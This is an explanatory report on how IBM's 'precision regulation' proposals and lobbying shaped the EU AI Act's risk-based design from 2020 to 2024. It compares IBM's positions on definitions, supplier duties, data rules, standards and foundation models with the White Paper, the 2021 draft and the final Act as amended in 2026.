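# IBM and the EU AI Act's risk-based design, 2020 to 2024

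## IBM's 2020 proposal and the EU's first plan for AI rules

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its risk-based design sorts AI systems into tiers by the harm they could do, and the duties on the companies behind them grow with the tier. IBM, the American technology company, argued for rules of this general kind a month before the EU published its first plan for AI rules. IBM calls this approach "precision regulation", meaning rules that apply to specific uses of AI in proportion to their risk, rather than to the technology itself. The company backed the Act as an example of that approach, but asked for changes that would keep most duties off suppliers of general-purpose tools and models, including IBM.

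The Act has four tiers.

| Tier | What the Act does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Bans the practice | An employer's software that reads workers' emotions from their faces, unless for medical or safety reasons |
| High risk | Allows the system on the market only if it meets requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy | Software that ranks job applicants |
| Limited risk | Requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with AI | A shop's customer-service chatbot |
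| Minimal risk | Adds almost no duties | A spam filter |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a White Paper on AI (a document that sets out options before any draft law) in February 2020 and the draft AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, reached a political deal in December 2023. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages from then on. The final text has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which the 2021 draft lacked.

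### What IBM sells

IBM sells mostly to other organisations, many of which buy tools for building AI rather than finished AI products. In its submission on the draft Act, IBM (2021) told the Commission that many of its products are general-purpose tools and APIs (interfaces through which one program calls on another), which customers in many industries use to develop and train systems with their own data. One such product is Watson Studio, a workspace of data-science tools. A bank could use it to build a model that scores loan applicants, and a retailer could use it to build one that forecasts demand. A law that regulates the tool would burden IBM in both cases, whereas a law that regulates its use would leave the retailer's model unregulated and put most of the work of complying for the loan model on the bank.

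IBM therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the second kind of law. That does not make its argument wrong, and the company has also made the argument without referring to its sales. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, told US senators that people can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, and that the rules for desks and airplanes are not based mainly on the wrench (Montgomery, 2023).

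Accounts of IBM's importance in AI in 2020 differ. In response to a call for information from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, IBM cited the research firm IDC, which had ranked it the largest provider of AI software platforms in 2019, for the fifth year running. The journalists Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, described a company that had lagged its sector for years and had staked its future on AI and cloud services without much revenue growth from either. Both accounts can be true if IBM led a market that was still small compared with the rest of its business. Brody and Carville also thought that leading the debate on AI rules gave IBM a chance to look like a technology leader again.

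### The precision regulation paper

IBM published "Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence" on 21 January 2020, the day before its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, was due to lead a panel on AI at Davos. The two heads of the IBM Policy Lab, a new in-house think tank, wrote the paper. One was based in Washington and the other in Brussels. Other companies were taking similar positions. CIO Dive noted that Google's chief executive had called for AI regulation in an op-ed two days earlier, and that Microsoft's president, also at Davos, said the world should not wait for the technology to mature.

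Chris Padilla, IBM's head of government affairs, told Brody and Carville that if companies refused all rules, or waited, governments would probably react to some incident with "prescriptive, top-down regulation". IBM therefore wanted to propose rules before that happened, somewhat stricter than industry would write alone and looser than governments might impose.

Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), in *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, built their scheme on three pillars. The first is accountability in proportion to the risk of the application and to each company's role in it. The second is transparency about where a company uses AI, how, and why the system reaches its results. The third is fairness and security, which companies should confirm by testing for bias before deployment and again during use. From these pillars they derived five duties for companies:

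1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for internal guidance and for bodies such as an ethics board.
2. Assess the risk. Every company makes a quick first assessment of its system, and a higher-risk use calls for a deeper one. For high-risk uses the company documents the process in detail, keeps the records for a minimum period and makes them auditable.
3. Disclose the purpose of the AI system to consumers and businesses. This does not extend to source code or trade secrets, and low-risk uses may need no such disclosure.
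4. Explain conclusions that could have significant implications for a person, and keep an audit trail of input and training data to make that possible.
5. Test for bias, robustness and security, both before sale or deployment and afterwards, and fix what the tests turn up.

The weight of each duty depends on the risk and on whether the company is a "provider" or an "owner" of the system (it can be both). The distinction is imprecise. Providers seem to be the organisations that contribute research, tools and APIs early in a system's life, and owners those that later train, manage, operate or own the models that go into commercial use. All of them share some responsibility for testing, but owners must ensure that their use of a system complies with anti-discrimination, safety, privacy and employment law.

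The paper and the Act use the word "provider" differently. If a bank trains a loan-scoring model with IBM's tools, the paper would call IBM the provider and the bank the owner. In the Act, a provider is the party that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Under that definition, the bank would be the provider. It would also be the "deployer", the Act's word for a party that uses a system in its professional activity. The paper's "provider" is close to the kind of supplier for which IBM later sought an exemption.

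### Two systems under IBM's test

Hagemann and Leclerc proposed that companies judge an AI system's risk by the potential for harm in its intended use, its level of automation, and how much the end user relies on it.

A chatbot that recommends restaurants would need only a cursory appraisal, because the worst likely outcome is a poor meal. It is fully automated, since no employee checks the answers, but reliance is slight because the diner can read the menu or leave. The bank's loan-scoring system would need the detailed and auditable assessment, an explanation for the applicant, records of the training data and repeated bias tests. A wrong score can lead to someone losing a home, and a model trained on past lending may mark down the same groups that past lenders did. Some banks let the score decide. Others ask a loan officer to sign off, but an officer who cannot see how the score was produced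 will tend to follow it, so reliance can stay high even where automation is only partial.

The restaurant chatbot is harder to assess if someone asks it whether a dish contains peanuts. The software and degree of automation are the same, but a diner with an allergy may rely on the answer completely. A company using IBM's test would take that reliance into account if it had foreseen the question, while a fixed rule for "restaurant chatbots" might well not cover it.

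The problem with the test is that the company that would bear the heavier duties applies it first. Hagemann and Leclerc do not explain how to combine the three factors or where high risk begins, so a bank could argue that a loan officer's signature takes its system out of the top risk class. That argument would be unlikely to succeed under the final Act, which lists the credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use.

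### The Commission's White Paper

Four weeks after IBM's paper, the European Commission proposed a different test in its White Paper. An application would be high-risk if it met two conditions. It had to operate in a sector where significant risks are likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use also had to be risky. The law would contain a complete list of these sectors. A hospital's appointment-scheduling system meets only the first condition, since a flaw in it would not normally do enough harm to justify legislation. The Commission made exceptions for uses that would count as high-risk in any sector, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places.

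Both tests depend on how the AI is used, but only the Commission's also depends on the sector. Finance is not among the Commission's example sectors, so the bank's loan-scoring system would have been high-risk only if legislators had put finance on the list or made a further exception for credit. The Commission may have expected them to, because one of its examples of human oversight for high-risk systems involves an AI system that rejects a credit card application. IBM's test covers the loan system without either change, so it was broader in that respect. The Scottish Government, in *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence*, found the two-part test clear but suspected that its simplicity would cause difficulty with complex uses. The draft Act of 2021 replaced the two-part test for stand-alone systems with a list of specific uses. This was closer to IBM's idea, except that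 legislators, rather than each company, would decide which uses were high-risk.

The two documents nearly agree on how to divide duties. The Commission wanted each obligation to fall on whoever is best placed to address the risk, which might be the developer while a system is being built and the deployer once it is in use. Hagemann and Leclerc wanted to assign responsibility based on who has better control in a given context.

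IBM was one of several parties circulating the idea of risk-based rules, and the dates give little evidence of whether the Commission got it from IBM. When IBM launched its paper, Bloomberg had already obtained a draft of the White Paper that applied new rules to "high-risk sectors", as Brody and Carville reported. IBM had also advised the EU's expert group on AI, which recommended avoiding unnecessarily prescriptive rules.

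### Voluntary standards or legal duties

The larger disagreement was over whether requirements should be mandatory. For high-risk applications, the European Commission proposed mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information, accuracy and human oversight. It also wanted these systems to pass a conformity assessment before reaching the market, which could include checks of the algorithms and data sets. For all other applications, it proposed a voluntary quality label.

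Hagemann and Leclerc also relied on voluntary measures above that line. They wanted disclosure to be the default and asked for policies that increase companies' responsibilities, so their paper is not a plea for self-regulation. It is hard to tell, though, which of the five duties they wanted in statute. They said explicitly that governments could encourage bias testing without "new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Standards bodies, such as CENELEC in Europe and NIST in the United States, would bring interested parties together to write definitions and benchmarks. Companies would adopt the resulting standards and certify to them voluntarily. In return, they might receive a liability safe harbour, a degree of legal protection for a company that can show it followed recognised good practice.

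If the bank never tested its loan model for bias, it would not get the safe harbour under IBM's proposal and would remain exposed to anti-discrimination law, which IBM wanted to apply in full to automated decisions. But somebody would first have to notice the discrimination and bring a case. Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system breaks the law if it fails to examine its data for bias, even if nobody has been harmed. A product that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard written for this purpose, is presumed to comply with the law, though this presumption does not protect against a claim for damages. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then show in another way that it meets the requirement.

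There was a decent case for IBM's version in 2020. Few agreed methods for measuring bias existed, a statute might have locked in poor ones, and a safe harbour gives companies a reason to test before regulators know what to require. The objection is that a safe harbour disadvantages people with claims against those companies. The Commission observed in the White Paper that people harmed by AI may struggle to get the evidence they need for a court case, and a liability shield would add to that difficulty. Whether the benefits would justify this depended on the quality of the standards, which nobody could judge in January 2020 because most of them did not yet exist.

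The paper also differs from the Act in proposing no tier of banned AI practices, naming no supervising authority and setting no penalties. Hagemann and Leclerc did, however, ask for an AI ethics official and for companies to carry out a risk assessment of every low-risk system, neither of which the Act requires.

### Polls and the public consultation

IBM released the paper together with a survey by the polling firm Morning Consult, according to an IBM press release that TMCnet (2020) carried. By IBM's account, 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred a "precision regulation" approach to technology, and fewer than 10% in either region supported broad regulation. These numbers deserve little weight because "precision regulation" is IBM's own flattering phrase, and the paper gives neither the wording of the questions nor the sample size. IBM also reported that nearly three in four Europeans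 and two-thirds of Americans supported regulations such as risk assessments and bias testing before deployment, which fits poorly with Hagemann and Leclerc's view that new AI-specific requirements for bias testing were unnecessary.

The Commission's consultation on the White Paper is a better measure of opinion, at least among organisations that respond to consultations. It ran from 20 February to 14 June 2020 and drew 1,216 contributions. The study *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) analysed 505 of them, about 40% from businesses and business associations. These respondents rated the importance of mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight at an average of 4.5 out of 5. Respondents were less united on IBM's central point, that new rules should be confined to high-risk applications. eucrim's *Commission: Interim Report on Consultation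 of AI White Paper* reported that 42.5% supported this and 30.6% were sceptical.

Stolton (2020), in *Stakeholders weigh in on EU's future AI plans*, reported objections that the Commission's plan did too little and that it did too much. The consumer organisation BEUC wanted a broader approach, and the rights group Access Now wanted outright bans on some uses, including indiscriminate biometric surveillance. The Center for Data Innovation, a research group, called the planned conformity assessments "onerous and counterproductive". The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body, asked the Commission to define high risk by context, including the probability and irreversibility of harm, an approach close to IBM's.

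A web search turns up no reply from IBM itself to the European Commission's AI white paper. One may be in the full set of responses that the Commission offers for download, but IBM mentioned none in its 2021 submission, where it cited the January 2020 paper as its earlier contribution on AI policy. Google announced its reply in a public post, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. IBM may also have contributed through a trade association. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU filed its answer, AmCham EU's *Consultation on the White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on the last day of the consultation. IBM's biography of Leclerc lists him as a vice-chair of the chamber's digital economy committee, though this is not evidence that he wrote any of the answer.

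## IBM's 2021 submission on the draft Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 already had the structure that IBM had argued for in 2020, with duties that depended on how a company used AI. In its submission, IBM welcomed that structure and asked for eight changes to the details. The final Act, Regulation 2024/1689, largely met two of these requests, on data quality and on the Commission's power to write technical rules, and partly met four others. On the seventh, it left regulators with access to source code. On the eighth, a longer preparation period, IBM got little in 2024 and rather more in 2026. These results do not show that IBM caused the changes, because other companies and several governments were pressing for changes to the same articles.

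IBM asked for no change to the bans in Article 5, or to the duty in Article 52 to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The draft's bans covered practices such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. They would have had little effect on IBM, because it had already said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. Legislators later added more bans. The newest, in the amending regulation on the EU's law database, EUR-Lex, took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover certain AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The chatbot duty is now in Article 50 and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

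### What counts as an AI system

The draft defined an AI system as software that is developed with at least one technique listed in an annex and can, for human-defined objectives, generate outputs that influence its environment. The annex included machine learning, but also statistical methods and search and optimisation. IBM objected that this could cover a great deal of ordinary software, such as a GPS system. It wanted to limit the definition to software whose outputs the developer cannot fully predict. It also wanted an explicit exclusion for "building block" tools such as Watson Studio, whose only purpose is to help customers build systems.

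Legislators dropped the draft's list of techniques. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs. This definition is narrower than the draft's, but it includes neither IBM's predictability test nor its exclusion for tools.

Under the predictability test, a bank could have argued that its credit scorecard was not AI at all, however many people it wrongly refused. Many lenders score applicants with a simple formula that adds points for income, debts and payment history, and the developer can work out every score by hand. The word "infers" leaves some room for the same argument. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) advise against applying the definition mechanically,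 but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means.

The missing exclusion for tools matters less to IBM than its place at the top of the submission suggests. Even if Watson Studio counts as an AI system, it is high-risk only when its intended purpose is a use the Act treats as high-risk.

### Software for employers

IBM overstated the draft's scope when it complained that all human-resources applications were classed as high-risk, which it said would stifle innovation. Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, covered AI for recruiting and selecting people, making decisions on promotion and dismissal, and allocating tasks to workers and monitoring them. It did not cover, for example, a chatbot that tells employees how many days of leave they have left. IBM had a better point about minor tasks within the listed areas. Software that converts CVs into a common format is arguably part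 of recruitment, but it makes no decisions about candidates.

The final Act keeps employment on the list but, in Article 6(3), exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, for example, so the CV converter would probably qualify. Systems that automatically evaluate people's personal characteristics, known as profiling, are never exempt, so software that ranks applicants stays high-risk.

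This comes close to the use-by-use treatment that IBM recommended. Like IBM's 2020 paper, it lets the provider make the first judgment about its own system. But the provider must document that judgment before launch and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept both duties and simplified the registration form.

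### Data without errors and users who fully understand

Article 10 of the draft required the data behind a high-risk system to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". IBM said the requirement for error-free data was impossible to meet. It suspected that the Commission meant the state of the art, and asked the Commission to say so. IBM proposed wording that would have required companies to vet data appropriately for errors and completeness "in accordance with industry standards".

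The rule in the European Commission's *Article 10* now requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and as complete and error-free as possible for the system's purpose. That removes the impossible demand without adopting IBM's benchmark. The difference could matter in a careless industry. A bank that checked its loan records no worse than other banks would have had a good defence under IBM's wording, whereas the final rule depends on what the bank could have done. Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act* quotes a version of the Act, still under negotiation, that included the phrase "appropriately vetted for errors", which IBM's submission also used, but legislators did not keep it.

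IBM's other objection was to Article 14, on human oversight. The draft required measures to enable the people overseeing a system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. IBM replied that a developer cannot guarantee what a user will understand. Under the final Article 14, the provider must enable these people to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The practical change is modest, because the draft did not require a guarantee of understanding either.

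### Who answers for a system built on IBM's tool

IBM's main concern was the legal position of suppliers whose customers use their products to build high-risk systems. Article 28 of the draft made any company a provider if it placed such a system on the market, or put it into service, under its own name. Recital 60, in the non-binding preamble, called for suppliers of software tools, pre-trained models and data to cooperate with providers "as appropriate". IBM agreed with this division of responsibility but wanted the articles to state it explicitly.

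IBM's submission proposed two amendments. Under the first, a customer that trains or modifies an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk would count as the provider. The second said that suppliers of "software, software tools and components, pre-trained models and data" should not be considered providers. IBM took this list from Recital 60 but left out the recital's statement that these suppliers should cooperate with providers and users. That statement would have stayed in the preamble, which is not legally binding.

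Suppose a bank uses Watson Studio to train a credit-scoring system on its own loan records, and then uses the system under its own name. In this case, the three texts differ only in IBM's position. Under all of them, the bank is both the provider and the deployer (the "user", in the draft) of this high-risk system. It has to examine its data for errors and bias, write the technical documentation, design the system for human oversight and carry out the conformity assessment.

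| | 2021 draft | IBM's amendment | Final Article 25, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of the scoring system | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| IBM's status | Not spelled out | Expressly not a provider | A third-party supplier |
| What IBM owes the bank | Cooperation "as appropriate", in a non-binding recital | The same | Information, technical access and other help, on terms set in a written agreement |

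The written agreement has to cover whatever the bank needs to comply fully with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this duty applies to suppliers of "tools, services, components, or processes" as well as AI systems and models, so IBM would have it even if Watson Studio is not an AI system. Tools offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the bank also downloaded one of IBM's open-source bias-testing toolkits, it could not use this article to demand an agreement covering the toolkit.

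If IBM instead sells the bank something that is already an AI system, such as a general-purpose assistant, and the bank turns it into a credit scorer, the bank replaces IBM as the provider of the high-risk system, much as IBM's first amendment proposed. But IBM must cooperate closely with the bank. Since the 2026 amendments, that has explicitly included supplying technical documentation where relevant, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. IBM can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers may not turn the system into a high-risk one, but it then gives up customers who want to do so. If IBM sells a finished credit-scoring product under its own name, IBM is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

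The 2026 amendments also added breaches of these cooperation duties to a list that carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. It is unclear whether IBM could be fined this way if it supplies only tools, because the new entry refers to "providers and operators" and the Act's definition of an operator does not mention tool suppliers.

### Control over the use and knowledge of the tool

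IBM argues for this division because the bank controls the use, the loan records, the cut-off score and when a loan officer steps in. An audit of the tool before sale would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether the bank's model treats two groups of applicants differently.

However, the submission's own description of Watson Studio suggests a weakness in this argument. IBM wrote that some of its components automatically manage the "robustness and fairness" of customers' models. Suppose one of these components miscalculates a fairness measure. The bank runs the check, gets a reassuring number and goes on refusing too many applicants from one group. The bank chose the use, but it may have no way to see the fault, and only IBM can repair the component. Other customers have the same component, and each sees only its own results.

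The problem is worse with pre-trained models. A bank that trains a model from scratch can inspect every record used to train it, but a bank that adapts a model IBM has already trained also takes on whatever that model learned from data the bank has never seen. Testing may show that the scores are unfair but not why, and the bank may be unable to remove the cause. IBM's amendment treated a data-science workspace and a pre-trained model the same way, although IBM's argument is much stronger for the workspace.

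IBM also gave the Commission a reason to doubt the amendment. It described roles in the AI market as fluid, and noted that either the original developer or a later user might be the right party to test a system for bias, depending on how the system responds to new training data. That is an argument for looking at each case, but the amendment would have settled the matter in advance for suppliers of tools and pre-trained models.

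Missing information can also obstruct regulators, and Article 75(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, provides for this. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it cannot get information about the underlying general-purpose model, it can ask the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to enforce access. The office then has at most 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

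The bank's control over the use is thus a good reason to make it the provider, but not to leave IBM with no binding duty. Article 25 roughly follows this division. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the result as obligations that cascade through the supply chain via mandatory information flows. Much depends on the contract, though, and a small lender has little power to negotiate with IBM. The AI Office may publish model terms to help, but their use is voluntary.

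### Technical rules, source code and regulators

The draft allowed the Commission to write "common specifications", its own technical rules for high-risk systems, wherever harmonised standards did not exist or seemed insufficient. IBM wanted the Commission to ask the European standards bodies first and step in only if the resulting standard fell short. IBM gave little explanation, but companies help write standards and have less influence over rules the Commission adopts itself.

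The final Act follows IBM's order, with standards first and Commission specifications as a fallback. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must first request a standard. It may write specifications only if the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline, deliver something that does not match the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. Even then, it must wait if it expects to publish a reference to a suitable standard within a reasonable period. IBM's wording covered inadequate standards but did not clearly cover standards that were never delivered. That gap would have mattered, because the standards are late. So far the Commission has preferred to wait. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that it was not considering specifications of its own.

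IBM was least successful on source code. The draft gave market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that enforce the Act, access to a high-risk system's source code on a reasoned request if they needed it to check compliance. IBM asked the Commission to delete this power. It argued that regulators did not need the code, and that disclosing it could endanger trade secrets and went against established practice in international digital trade. The European Commission's *Article 74* keeps the power but adds one condition, that the authority must first have exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

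This seems a reasonable compromise, because a machine-learning system's behaviour usually depends more on its training data than on its code, and the same article gives authorities full access to that data where they need it. But an authority that suspects the documentation does not match the software may have no way to check without seeing the code.

IBM asked for a single point of contact but did not make clear whether it meant one per country or one for the whole EU. It complained that the draft provided for an authority in each member state and no single contact, which it thought inconsistent with a harmonised law. IBM probably wanted one for the whole EU, because the draft already expected one authority in each country to serve as the official contact. The final Act requires each member state to designate a single point of contact, so a company that sells across the EU still has 27.

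The 2026 amendments may bring IBM closer to what it wanted, though in a different way. They put the AI Office in sole charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so an IBM assistant built on IBM's own model could have one regulator for the whole EU. The national authority that supervises the bank's finances would normally still oversee the bank's scoring system.

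### The postponed deadline

The draft Act would have applied 24 months after it entered into force, a period IBM said was too short. With the EU's medical device rules in mind, it warned that the bodies that certify high-risk systems would need time to hire and train staff, and that the harmonised standards had to be ready.

The 2024 Act kept the 24-month transition period for high-risk uses on the Annex III list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, which made the deadline 2 August 2026. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, got another year, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* sets out.

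The EU then postponed both dates. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027, 40 months after the Act entered into force, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, after 48 months. According to the National Law Review, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The European Parliament and Council cited delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities. IBM had been right to worry about the standards five years earlier. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that work on the standards continues.

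As of December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Nor do a supplier's duties under Article 25, which are in the same part of the Act. If the bank puts its scoring system into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if the bank later changes the design significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

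## The 2023 dispute over foundation models

In 2021, IBM asked that suppliers of pre-trained models not count as providers, which looked like a technical point at the time. By November 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a dispute over such models was holding up the whole Act. Legislators disagreed about whether to put duties on the companies that make the models or only on those that apply them to a particular use. IBM argued for rules on use, mostly to an American audience. Its views on the texts that EU negotiators were discussing are harder to establish.

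### Models with no single purpose

A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and other companies can adapt to many tasks. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) described such models as possible building blocks for hundreds of single-purpose systems. A bank might use the same model to draft internal emails, which is minimal risk under the Act's tiers; to answer customers' questions, which requires the bank to tell them that they are dealing with AI; and to score loan applicants, which is high-risk.

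The 2021 draft sorted systems by their intended purpose, the use for which the provider designed them. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, traced this idea to EU product law, which assumes that a product has one well-defined purpose. It called the draft "a poor fit for foundation models". Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, likened the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

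If legislators classified a foundation model by its declared purpose, its maker would have almost no duties until a customer chose a risky use. Classifying models by everything they could do would make nearly all of them high-risk, including one that customers use only to draft emails. The remaining option was to regulate the model itself, whatever its use, an approach that IBM's "precision regulation" was meant to avoid.

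### The rival proposals

If the bank built its credit-scoring system on another company's foundation model, the four main proposals would have put different duties on that company.

| Proposal | What the model's maker would owe |
|---|---|
| Council, late 2022 | Some of the requirements for high-risk systems, with the details left to the Commission |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test the model, and document it for companies that build on it |
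| Spanish presidency, November 2023 | Document the model's performance and limits and show compliance with copyright law; for the most powerful models, also register the model, assess systemic risks and meet auditing obligations |
| France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Publish a description of the model, with no sanctions at first |

The Council had started close to IBM's position. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), its first text, in 2021, left general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone put it to a regulated use. Later Council presidencies, which rotate among governments every six months, reversed this. But *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, pointed out that the Council's 2022 text postponed the hard questions.

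In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed to class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk if they produced complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would cover many activities that are not risky at all. Parliament dropped the idea and instead wrote Article 28b, which applied to foundation models regardless of risk category. The article would also have required makers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

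The Spanish presidency sought a compromise in the trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. After the trilogue of 24 October, Parliament seemed ready to accept stricter duties for "high-impact" models and lighter ones for the rest. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria for "high-impact" models within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, but Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), Spain also proposed giving the Commission sole power to investigate and enforce some of the duties.

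On 9 November, France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Taylor Wessing attributed the change to pressure from domestic companies, and named Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's Mistral as firms that feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), the three governments located the inherent risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", which is nearly IBM's formula. They wanted every developer to publish a model card, a document that might list the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations and the results of bias studies. Codes of conduct would cover the rest. The EU could later consider sanctions if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches.

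The Commission offered a softer version of the tiers on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and proposed to identify models with systemic risk, at first, by the computing power used to train them. Talks on 27 November made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The December deal kept two tiers and made the duties binding.

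### IBM's argument for regulating use

IBM set out its position in "A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models", which it had published by May 2023. Its authors were Christina Montgomery, the AI ethics leader Francesca Rossi and Joshua New of the IBM Policy Lab. IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models* summarises the guide's four requests to policymakers:

1. Promote transparency.
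2. Use flexible approaches.
3. Distinguish between different kinds of business models.
4. Study emerging risks carefully.

Above all, IBM wanted any framework to be risk-based and "appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". The request about business models could help IBM, which, as Montgomery told US senators, does not sell to consumers.

IBM accepted that foundation models can amplify known risks such as bias and create new ones such as hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false content. It argued that rules on how the models are used would cover these risks too. In her Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, Montgomery called it "a serious error" to regulate generative AI in isolation rather than regulate its applications. She said that a risk-based approach keeps working when the technology changes in unforeseen ways. This is a real advantage, because a rule on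 credit scoring applies whether the score comes from a simple formula, a foundation model or a technology not yet invented.

Her comparison of AI to a wrench is less convincing. A mechanic puts the wrench away when the airplane is finished, but the bank's system runs on the foundation model every time it scores an applicant. The model is more like an engine, which aviation regulators certify separately from the aircraft. However, a regulator knows what to test in an engine because it has a known job, which is much less true of a foundation model.

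Montgomery also told Congress that the law should require AI developers to disclose technical information about a model's development and performance, as well as the data used to train it. Such a rule fits awkwardly with the wrench analogy because it would apply to the technology itself. The duty would fall on the model's maker and, as she worded it, would not depend on what customers do with the model.

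IBM could reply that disclosure supports the rules on use, because a bank cannot properly assess its scoring system without knowing something about the model inside it. That defence is reasonable, but by making it IBM would concede that regulating uses may require some regulation of models, and the remaining disagreement would be about how much. IBM's request resembles the Spanish presidency's basic tier, and on training data it goes beyond the examples the three governments gave for their model cards. It omits Parliament's duties to test a model and reduce its risks. However, Montgomery was addressing Congress, and there is no evidence that IBM asked for the same disclosure duty in Brussels.

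### Licensing and liability

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, urged the US government not to require companies to get a licence before building or releasing certain AI systems. He argued that licences would raise costs, hurt small and open-source developers and entrench a few large companies. He cited semiconductors as a precedent, because governments regulate when, where and how people use chips but have never licensed their invention. None of the four EU proposals included a licence, so his argument applied mainly to US policy.

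Krishna also said that companies that create or deploy AI should be accountable for harm. He did not want another Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post. But his objection was to a broad shield "irrespective of reasonable care", so it was compatible with the safe harbour that IBM had proposed in 2020 for companies that follow recognised standards.

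In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) narrowed the commitment further. She told senators that AI needed no new liability framework and that expert agencies, rather than private individuals, should enforce AI rules. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refused could still sue under existing law, such as discrimination law, but could not sue the bank or the model's maker for breaking the new AI rules.

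### How IBM made its case

A web search turns up no statement by IBM itself on Article 28b, the Spanish tiers or the three governments' paper. The closest is *AI is getting smarter. With foundation models, proper guardrails are crucial*, an article by the head of IBM Research in Europe (Curioni, 2023). He praised the Commission's draft as an example of precise regulation and asked policymakers to assess whether existing frameworks could deal with foundation models. He published the article in early June, before Parliament adopted its position, and did not discuss the rival texts.

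Trade associations were much more specific. Six of them signed BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023), dated 27 November, including the Information Technology Industry Council and BSA itself, a software group to which IBM belongs. They objected that the proposals for foundation models departed from the Act's technology-neutral approach, and they opposed extra requirements on copyrighted training data. IBM did not sign the statement in its own name. Its general position is close to theirs, but membership does not show that it agreed with every sentence, and the objection on copyright is not in Montgomery's testimony.

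On 5 December, the day before the scheduled final trilogue, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including universities, chipmakers and AI start-ups. The group promotes open AI development, in which outsiders can examine, use and build on the technology. It also planned to inform policymakers about "precision regulation for AI", adopting IBM's slogan. Its list of aims does not mention the AI Act, and there is no evidence that IBM chose the launch date because of the trilogue.

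The launch was relevant to the unresolved question of how the Act should treat open-source AI. Agence Europe had reported that the Spanish presidency wanted to abolish exemptions for open-source models. O'Brien (2023), in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*, noted that negotiators were still debating an exemption for some free and open-source components. IBM's Chris Padilla told him that raising fears about open-source innovation was "a classic regulatory capture approach", and compared it to Microsoft's past opposition to open-source rivals of Windows and Office. The article does not quote IBM on the exemption itself.

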